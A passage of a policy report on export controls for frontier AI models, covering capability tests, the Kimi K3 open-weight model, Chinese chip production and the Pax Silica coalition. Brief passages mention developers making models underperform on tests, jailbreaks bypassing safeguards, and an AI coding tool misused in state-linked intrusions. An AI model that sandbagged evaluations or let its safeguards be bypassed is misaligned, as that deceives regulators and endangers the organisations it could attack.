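The June letter named two products, which avoided the problem of choosing a parameter. This was quick, but it gave other governments nothing to add to their own control lists and left out any rival model with the same abilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category of the American control list. A club of governments would also have to choose technical features, and the two obvious ones are the amount of computing used in training and the model's test results.

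A computing threshold is easier to apply. The developer knows the figure, and an inspector can check it roughly against the number of chips and the length of the training run. But members would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved, as with the Compute Pause Button. It also doesn't account for the improvements a developer can make after training by giving a model more time to work on a problem or connecting it to other software. A small model built for hacking could be more dangerous than a much larger one built for conversation.

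Capability tests measure the danger more directly. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. A score on this test helps explain why officials worried about Mythos better than the number of operations used to train it.

But test scores are less stable than a tank's volume. Suppose a club decided to require an export license for any model that could complete a simulated attack on a company network in at least 25% of attempts, and a model succeeded once in ten tries. Its true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%, so officials could not tell whether it met the threshold. More attempts would narrow that range and need not cost much. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure from Britain's National Cyber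 Security Centre (NCSC) of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack, so 100 attempts would cost about £6,500.

Other problems would be harder to fix with money. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but customers use it with the safeguards on. Members would have to decide which version the list described, and a new jailbreak could let users bypass the safeguards overnight. A developer also can't know a model's score before training it, and might have an incentive to make it perform badly in the test.

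The best option is probably to use both. Developers would submit any model above a low computing threshold for testing, and the results would determine whether it needed a licence. The 2025 weights control partly did this by combining a computing threshold with an exemption based on benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI can already test models together. They could do roughly the same job for a club as the Australia Group's technical experts do, although new AI models appear much faster than new versions of the equipment the Group controls, such as fermenters.

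The Australia Group's first factor for listing an item is whether anyone has used it to do harm, and a model that can find software flaws would easily meet it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The harder factors to meet are whether a control would hinder such groups and whether governments could enforce it at a reasonable cost.

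### A refused account

Suppose a Brazilian security company asks Anthropic for access to Mythos 5, and the US government refuses because it suspects that a Chinese intelligence service is behind the request. Under the Australia Group's rules, the US would then notify the other members of the denial.

It is not clear what they would do with it. The company's next choices would be OpenAI and Google, which are under the same government's jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the United States and China as, in practice, the only producers of the most capable general models, and a Chinese supplier would be outside the club. As with Nvidia's chips, the United States doesn't need other governments' licensing offices to stop a developer's closest commercial rivals from undercutting it.

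A notification could still help against resale. If a British company with lawful access to Mythos offered to run the Brazilian company's questions for a fee, the British government could warn it not to. This would work for a restricted model with a few hundred institutional customers, all known to officials. If a member country later produced a comparable model, the no-undercut commitment would matter more, but members would have to define when two models were "essentially identical". Comparing specifications would not be enough, because two models with different designs and sizes might be equally good at breaking into a network.

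The system would not work for a public service such as Fable 5. A refused customer can open another account under a different name in minutes, and the company usually decides whom to refuse, often with software, long before any official hears of it, so a confidential message between foreign ministries would arrive far too late. It would be more useful for companies to tell each other the payment details, network addresses and methods of customers they had banned for hacking. Governments might have to protect companies that did this from privacy and competition claims, and make sure that wrongly suspected customers could appeal, since one mistake could otherwise lock a business out of every leading model.

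### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

All of these measures assume that the buyer has to ask somebody. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after the United States withdrew its order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results:

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
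|---|---|---|
| **Full control of the target in ExploitBench** | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable |
| **Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network** | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| **Completed the whole attack** | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

K3's overall ExploitBench score was 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, and anyone with the weights could try to remove the safeguards.

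The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models than the testers did. K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark. Still, the gap was large on the hardest tasks, where K3 never took full control of a target and the best closed models did so about half the time.

Estimating the lag in months from these results takes some guesswork. The NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. K3 averaged just over half of a similar attack in July. If the two tests are comparable, K3 was four to six months behind on this kind of task. The lag in finding and exploiting difficult flaws may have been longer, and K3 had not closed it by late July. Anthropic reported in the spring that its Mythos preview had found critical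 vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and K3 had shown nothing close to that. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

A lag of four to six months is shorter than almost any delay in the existing regimes. The control on peptide synthesizers, for instance, took more than two years. Members of a similar group that began discussing a model like Mythos in June 2026 might still be discussing it when somebody published an equally capable model. Only a national order like the American letter is fast enough, and the United States achieved that speed by skipping the consultation that makes such a group valuable.

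Once weights are public, neither the developer nor a licensing officer can control them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, although restricting them does little to stop someone from running a finished model. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of three H100 servers. Those servers contain 24 chips in total, well below the American limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which is equivalent to 757 such chips.

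### What a few months are worth

A short delay can still be useful if people use it to develop protections that last after the control has failed. BIS argued in 2025 that releasing each generation of models in stages would give people time to understand the risks and develop protections before the weights spread. Under Project Glasswing, the protections are software repairs. If a browser maker uses Mythos to find a flaw in April and repairs it by July, an attacker who gets an equally good open model in October can't use that flaw against any computer that has installed the update.

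The advantage to defenders also accumulates, because each new model can go to them first. Wassenaar's members have accepted a similar tradeoff for computers. The threshold above which their controls apply keeps rising, so the controls delay buyers but don't stop them.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly organisations fix their security flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. They also warn that AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital that takes a year to install an update gains nothing from a six-month delay. A delay of months may also help less against biological weapons, since a new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

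The delay is also more useful when defenders in friendly countries can use the model in the meantime. The June order prevented this for 18 days. Chatham House points out that the order shut out cyber defenders and AI safety institutes in allied countries, and that holding back a release does not slow the development of the next model. French and American banks run much of the same software, so keeping Mythos from a French bank's engineers left flaws in place that attackers could later use against both.

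## China as non-member, target and rival supplier

China is a harder problem for an AI club than it has been for the Australia Group, and Kimi K3 is only one reason. China never joined the Group, but its own chemical and biological controls mostly follow the Group's lists. In AI, China is the main target of the chip controls, makes its own AI chips, and publishes some of the best open-weight models.

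### Copying lists and joining one regime

In October 2002 China issued one set of export rules for biological agents and equipment and another for certain chemicals and chemical equipment. Each set included a catch-all clause and a control list that drew heavily on the Australia Group's. At first, the chemical list covered about half of the precursors that the Group controlled but the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list. In a 2003 white paper, the Chinese government nevertheless called its lists basically the same as the Group's. It revised the biological list in 2006.

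Similar lists do not guarantee similar enforcement, and after 2002 the United States continued to sanction Chinese companies for sales to Iran. China also copied the lists without taking on the duty to consult, so it could license the export of a fermenter without knowing that Switzerland had already denied a license for it. The Group has kept some contact with China, which Brockmann lists among the countries that received bilateral outreach in 2012–13.

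China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and gained access to the members' denial notifications. It also accepted the group's rule that new customers without recognised nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. But it kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which has facilities outside safeguards. China argued that an agreement made before it joined covered these sales. The United States disagreed, but China supplied four more reactors, the last of which began operating in 2022.

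Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group also gave China a say over who else could join. In 2016 it held up India's application on the grounds that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members could not agree to admit it.

This record suggests that China will copy a technical list when it accepts the list's purpose, but will protect its freedom to make deals it considers important. It had accepted the purpose of the chemical and biological weapons lists by joining the treaties that ban those weapons, but it has no reason to accept the purpose of controls meant to keep it behind in AI.

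### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them without extreme ultraviolet machines. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

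Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, so a count of dies can be twice a count of chips. Huawei had stockpiled dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chips assembled from this stock add to China's supply, but they are weak evidence of how many it could make once the stock ran out.

The 910C can do about 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives:

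TPP = 780 × 16 = 12,480

This is about 79% of the figure for Nvidia's H200 and 23% of that for the newer B300. Huawei's 2025 output would equal about 158,000 H100s by Kessler's estimate and about 630,000 by SemiAnalysis's.

Huawei's plans suggest slow progress. In September 2025 it said its 960 chip, due in late 2027, would do 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That is a TPP of 16,000, about the same as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. By this measure, Huawei expected to be five years behind Nvidia. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American policy, but Huawei's roadmap is consistent with his claim.

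Weaker chips matter less if a company can connect more of them. Huawei sells a system of 384 910Cs that can do about 300,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same generation, though Huawei's system uses roughly four times as much electricity. The total number of chips therefore limits Huawei more than the performance of each chip. Chris McGuire, a former US official who supports strict controls, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027.

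China has bought few H200s even though the United States now licenses them, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. After his trip to China, President Trump said, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But the small number of orders weakens the argument that selling chips to China would stop it from building its own industry, because China may do so whether or not it can buy American chips.

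### When China is the other supplier

Suppose a club refuses to license 20,000 H200s for a data centre in Central Asia because it suspects the real customer is an intelligence service. The data centre's operator could then ask Huawei for about 25,000 910Cs, which would have the same total processing performance. China would have no duty to consult the club and might welcome the sale.

A shortage of chips makes such a sale less likely for now. Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. If Huawei's output grew faster than Chinese demand, however, the club would face the undercutting that export control regimes exist to prevent, and the main competitor would not be a member.

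Unlike exporting chips, publishing model weights does not reduce the supply for Chinese users. In July 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI cheaper and easier to obtain, especially for developing countries, and described open-source AI as humanity's common asset (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026*, 2026). China can therefore weaken controls on American models by releasing its own for free, and gain goodwill by doing so.

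### Objections to closed clubs

Many states read China's three UN resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology as accusing the existing export control regimes of denying others the benefits of scientific cooperation. Brockmann thinks the resolutions won support because they combined several older grievances, including some about unilateral sanctions and individual licensing decisions, under the heading of export controls. States that voted for them were therefore not always voting against the Australia Group. Votes have also shifted slightly against the resolutions. Argentina, a member of the Group, abstained on the first two and voted against the third.

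China made a similar objection in November 2026, when the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, signed a declaration on protecting those supply chains. Its foreign ministry said AI should benefit all humanity and opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in the wording of VOA (2026).

The Australia Group can answer such criticism by pointing to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. An AI club could do the same only if it limited itself to AI for those weapons. It would also have to explain why its members could use the technology themselves while deciding who else should have it.

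*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from China's Fudan University, argues that inspections and demands for customer data under a draft BIS rule could turn a data centre in Europe or Southeast Asia into a US "enclave". The draft, which the press reported on in March 2026, would have applied worldwide. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks. For projects with more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

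The White House distanced itself from the draft, and BIS withdrew it within days of the reports. Fudan's worst cases depend on guesses about how officials would have applied it. But the complaint about investment is hard to dismiss, because making a buyer invest in the supplier's industry does not show that the buyer's chips are safe from diversion. A former Biden administration official whom Fudan quotes also worried that the government wanted to use the licences to bargain with allies. A club that attached commercial conditions to its licences would make China's criticism more convincing, even to the club's own members.

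### A rival organisation

China has also proposed an international organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, a year after the proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, with headquarters in the city (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). These aims are broad enough to commit the founders to very little, and Xinhua mentions no common rules on exports.

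The forum's membership is more significant, because China can now use it to offer models, training and perhaps hardware to countries whose help a club would need to trace chips. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. BIS singled out Brazil and Indonesia, among others, for chip licence requirements that November, and Kazakhstan is an adherent of the Australia Group. Members can still cooperate with the United States, so a club could still compete for their help.

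### Rare earths

China has more leverage over minerals than over AI rules. It accounts for about 60% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 94% of permanent magnet production, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. Rare-earth magnets go into cars, weapons and the precision motors of chipmaking machines, so members of a chip export-control group need them to make the goods they would control.

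China has used this leverage in response to chip controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October it announced a rule that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. China would have decided case by case whether to license exports used to make advanced chips.

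China suspended the October rule after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce in South Korea, and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force, which lets China slow rare-earth shipments without announcing a new ban. Shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis of that year's three Trump-Xi meetings.

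If China fully carried out its threat to restrict mineral exports, it would end the truce and give other countries a stronger reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. But these take years to build, while a carmaker can run out of magnets in weeks. The United States reportedly eased some technology controls in 2025 in exchange for minerals, so China has reason to think the threat works.

### A club against China

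Governments could form a club to contain China, admit China to a club, or run a club without China while reaching a separate understanding with it on the most dangerous risks.

A containment club is closest to existing policy. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, predicted that such a club would have less support and weaker restrictions than CoCom. They argued, as Lind and Mastanduno later did, that China threatens American allies less directly than the Soviet Union did and trades with them more. They added that losing Chinese customers would cut the income that chip companies spend on research.

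Later events have partly confirmed the prediction. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls of 2023 showed more cooperation than it might suggest, but they left much of the trade with China unrestricted. Dutch and Japanese companies also depend on Chinese minerals, so a stricter group would expose them to the risk of retaliation as well as lost sales.

The club would be most effective for items that China cannot yet make well, such as lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's low chip output is evidence that controls on these items matter, although it does not show how much of the shortfall they caused. Controls on chip sales to other countries would work as long as Huawei had few chips to export. Controls on models would do little, because a club aimed at China would give Chinese developers no reason to keep their weights private.

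### A club that China could join

China meets some of the Australia Group's membership criteria. It belongs to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, exports goods on the Group's control lists and has export controls based on those lists. It would have more difficulty with other criteria, such as being a treaty party "in good standing", because American officials have questioned its compliance. Any existing member could also block its admission.

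Admitting China to a group that controls AI chips would defeat the group's purpose. The United States would have to send China confidential reports on why it had refused sales to Chinese companies. Those reports could reveal US sources and help the companies find another way to buy the chips. If the group decided by consensus, China could also block every new control list entry aimed at it, as Russia has done at Wassenaar.

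Chinese membership makes more sense for a narrow list of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because neither China nor the United States wants terrorists to have that help. Besides licensing exports, China would have to stop its developers from publishing any model that failed an agreed test. That would be hard to reconcile with its promotion of open models as a public good. The United States would have to accept the same limit on its own developers and let Chinese experts help write the test. Each side might worry that the other would use the test to find weaknesses in its models or to delay a competitor.

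China could also adopt another group's control list without joining the group, as it did in 2002. This would require no vote and no exchange of secrets. But someone would first have to write a list worth adopting, and the abandoned American entry for model weights did not cover published weights.

### An understanding beside a club

The third arrangement separates the contest over chips from the risks both countries share, and the talks in 2026 are a first trial of it. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, where the United States proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the US trade representative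 said the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which China had long wanted to discuss.

Six days later both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. This was quicker than negotiating a control list, and China accepted it without a concession on chips. But the notification system was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use the next meeting to work out how to send warnings and share methods for testing advanced models.

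Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Trump said there would be "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no statement released after the talks included the military agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Centrum.cz adds that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear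 weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations than the 2024 agreement, but neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

The Shenzhen meeting provides better evidence on whether the two tracks can coexist. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day, but Xi still met Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both leaders had other reasons to keep talking, including the trade truce due to expire in January, so the talks might not survive a tighter control at a time when China had less to lose.

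An understanding between China and the United States is the easiest of the three arrangements to start because it needs only two governments and does not require them to agree on chips. It would also include China, the only supplier of leading models outside the likely membership of a club. So far, though, it consists only of a promised channel and a spoken assurance. An incident notice would usually arrive after the damage had begun, so it could limit the harm from an accident but would not keep a dangerous model from spreading. To prevent that spread, the two governments would have to agree on which test results should stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, and neither has publicly proposed such a rule.

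## Pax Silica: the US-led coalition on AI supply chains

The United States already leads a large coalition on AI supply chains that does not include China or Russia. The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to cover everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Its members want to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off for political reasons. They worry most about depending on China for rare earths and other minerals, though their declarations don't name China. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA. Many members also hope for investment and better access to American technology.

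Pax Silica includes most of the governments that an AI export control club would need. So far they have published no agreement on which exports to license.

### From seven signatories to 26

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories to the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts give longer lists, probably because several more governments attended the launch without signing.

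The coalition then grew much faster than any export control regime has. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, India in February and Sweden in March, followed by Finland, the Philippines and Norway. Ten more countries signed in one week in June, according to a State Department list reported by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, put the number at 26 in late November. By comparison, the Australia Group has admitted two countries since 2007. Joining Pax Silica is easy because the declaration is not legally binding and new members don't have to change their laws.

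In spring 2026 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, expected any new member to fill a gap in the supply chain, as Sweden does with its 5G equipment. Some later members fit this description. Chile mines copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal, but El Salvador's contribution is less obvious.

Germany signed in June. The EU, Greece and the Netherlands joined at the same time, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report that cites the Financial Times. The Dutch position is the least certain, because "joined" could mean that the Netherlands signed in June or only that it became a closer partner. It had attended the launch but chose to be a partner without signing, and the Atlantic Council noted in the spring that American officials were still trying to persuade it to sign. Without the Netherlands, the countries known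 to have signed by August add up to 25, the same as ITIF's total.

### Milder wording on enforcement

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the founding declaration in full. In the declaration's one sentence close to export control, the signatories say they "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement" of their policies to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern".

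Lithuania's foreign minister said in September 2026 that his country planned to join Pax Silica, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). The Lithuanian government has published a different version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* that omits nearly every phrase pointing at China. "Coordinating the enforcement" has become "cooperation on the enforcement", and the reference to countries of concern is gone. "Coercive dependencies" are now "excessive dependencies", and the overcapacity that distorts markets is no longer described as "state-backed".

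The Lithuanian copy is undated, so any explanation is a guess. Most likely, European governments found the milder text easier to sign. Whatever the reason, the coalition gained members while its language on enforcement weakened.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the first ten countries to have signed the founding declaration: the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU did not sign. No later signatory was known by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten on 3 December, but its dateline is 17 November, so it is weak evidence about the weeks in between.

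The signatories define sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the components, inputs and means of production behind them. Tulsa Today, a local news site, reprints the text. To qualify, a technology must also be dangerous in the wrong hands, in one of two ways:

- Its theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories.
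- Its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic and national security.

This definition is much broader than the Australia Group's test, which is whether an item could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Economic leverage alone is enough, so the definition could cover a magnet factory as well as an AI chip. It also has no measurable criteria, so a Japanese official reviewing an application to export an etching tool could not tell whether the tool is covered or whether the buyer is a "hostile actor".

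The ten governments also use the milder wording when they reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcing their "respective policies". Each country therefore enforces its own rules, and one that does not restrict chip sales to China has no such restriction to enforce. A second definition covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

The declaration neither includes nor promises a joint list of technologies. The State Department referred in its announcement to "agreeing on what must be protected", but the agreement consists of the definitions. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said more cautiously that the declaration would help countries reach a common understanding of sensitive technologies and share information about where supply chains need diversifying, according to Business Today.

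Any list would probably have to come from the five proposed working groups. They would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, cooperation on supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI. Export controls clearly fit only the last of these. The groups were still only proposals on 18 November, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, so results are unlikely before mid-2027.

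### Comparison with the Australia Group

| | Australia Group | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| **Common list** | Five control lists with technical parameters | General definitions, no published list |
| **Denial notifications** | Confidential reports of refusals and the reasons | None in the public texts; private exchanges unknown |
| **No-undercut commitment** | Members consult before approving an essentially identical sale | None in the public texts |
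| **Admission criteria** | Published, and include working export controls; all members must agree | None in the public texts; who approves new members is unknown |
| **Secretariat** | A small office in Australia's foreign ministry | The US State Department coordinates; any separate staff unknown |
| **Published guidelines** | Guidelines for licensing decisions since 2002 | None in the public texts |
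| **Decision rule** | Consensus | Unknown |

If South Korea refused to let a company sell high-bandwidth memory to a trader in Dubai because officials suspected that the real buyer was in China, the trader could place the same order with an American manufacturer. Under Australia Group rules, the United States would have to consult South Korea before approving the sale. Pax Silica doesn't require either government to tell the other anything, although both have declared the protection of sensitive technologies a "shared endeavour". South Korea could warn the UAE about the trader, since all three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it wouldn't have to.

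### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Most of the important chip suppliers are in Pax Silica member countries. But TSMC and ASML, the two companies that would be hardest to replace, are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which has signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Taiwan's difficulty is diplomatic, because only about a dozen governments formally recognise it and China objects when it joins organisations of states. It belongs to none of the four export control regimes. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, lists Taiwan as a guest at the coalition's launch, and the Atlantic Council later described it as a partner that had not signed.

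Taiwan's absence matters little for shipments of AI chips, which need American licences anyway. It would matter more in a club that shared confidential information, because some warnings would be most useful in Taiwan, such as one about the customer that apparently passed TSMC's processors to Huawei. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". An export control club could use a similar formula, or leave the United States to pass on warnings.

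The Netherlands could sign Pax Silica without accepting American policy on chipmaking equipment. Its government disagrees with the United States about how far to restrict ASML. Congress was adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence act by early December despite Dutch opposition, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The coalition in that title is a group of eight companies that wants to make Europe less dependent on both the United States and China. At its launch in Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

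### The Gulf states and Singapore

Singapore, Qatar and the UAE host leading AI chips or lie on the routes used to ship them, though they don't make them. Once the chips arrive, the host government is better placed than the producers to inspect a data centre, require it to identify its customers and stop a shipment at the port. The Australia Group lets countries that tranship listed goods apply to join only if they already control those goods, while Pax Silica has published no such condition.

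The Atlantic Council describes Singapore as a hub for data connections and the regional base of many American technology companies. The UAE and Qatar bring energy and government investment funds. At least three members have promised money from such funds, which may make it harder to refuse them chips or to insist on inspecting their data centres.

These countries also have a reason to prefer Pax Silica to the AI Diffusion Rule, the abandoned American plan for chip quotas. The rule put the UAE, India and Singapore in its second tier, and they resented the idea that they should stay at least a generation behind the best technology. Pax Silica's members promise to try to give trusted partners access to every part of the AI supply chain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a reversal and noted that no licensing requirements were attached to the promise yet.

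But joining did not exempt Singapore from American controls. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later the American rule on remote access introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent there. Of the six countries the rule singled out, only Singapore and the UAE belong to Pax Silica. Malaysia, another of the six, has joined China's rival AI organisation, according to The Standard. The coalition therefore includes only some of the countries whose help would be needed to trace chips.

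### Could it become a control regime?

The coalition's lack of rules after one year proves little, since the Australia Group took 17 years to adopt formal licensing guidelines. Pax Silica already has regular contact between the main suppliers, a definition that could be narrowed into a list, and a proposed working group on security. Russia is not a member, so it cannot block proposals. NE Global expected early work to include coordinated policies on export controls and foreign investment screening.

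A planned cargo-checking system could also help with tracing. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build the "Silicon Highway", which would begin in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, compare cargo manifests with customs declarations and other records, and use AI to identify risky consignments. Approved shippers would get through faster. The department offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract. Panama is far from the Southeast Asian routes that worry American officials most, although the money could pay for an expansion to other countries.

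The Australia Group's founders already had export controls and wanted to make them match, whereas Pax Silica's members came together mainly to build and buy things, and most of their work since has been of that kind. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement that favours growth over strict regulation of AI.

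Members describe the coalition in similar terms. The Philippines plans a 1,620-hectare technology hub under Pax Silica, which students, Indigenous groups and environmentalists oppose. In Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026), President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defends the hub as the country's best chance to take part in global discussions on AI. He also says nobody has signed anything yet, so even the investment side is at an early stage.

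The Atlantic Council distinguishes between American policies that "protect" technology, such as export controls, and those that "promote" trusted suppliers. It sees Pax Silica as an attempt to build an economic order rather than just to deny things to China. It recommends adding more mineral processing in the countries that mine the ore, easier movement of skilled workers, and common standards, none of which is an export control.

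The United States has also sent mixed signals about what it wants to protect. Helberg defended selling some Nvidia chips to China at the briefing where he presented the coalition, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. In November, President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of moving Nvidia chips to China illegally, reportedly against the wishes of his commerce secretary. Other members have little reason to give up sales before the United States settles its own position.

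For now, Pax Silica is mainly a pact on investment and supply security, and turning the whole pact into an export control regime could drive members away. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's organisation. A few of the main suppliers could agree on a control list more easily, but they would need the Netherlands and some arrangement with Taiwan.
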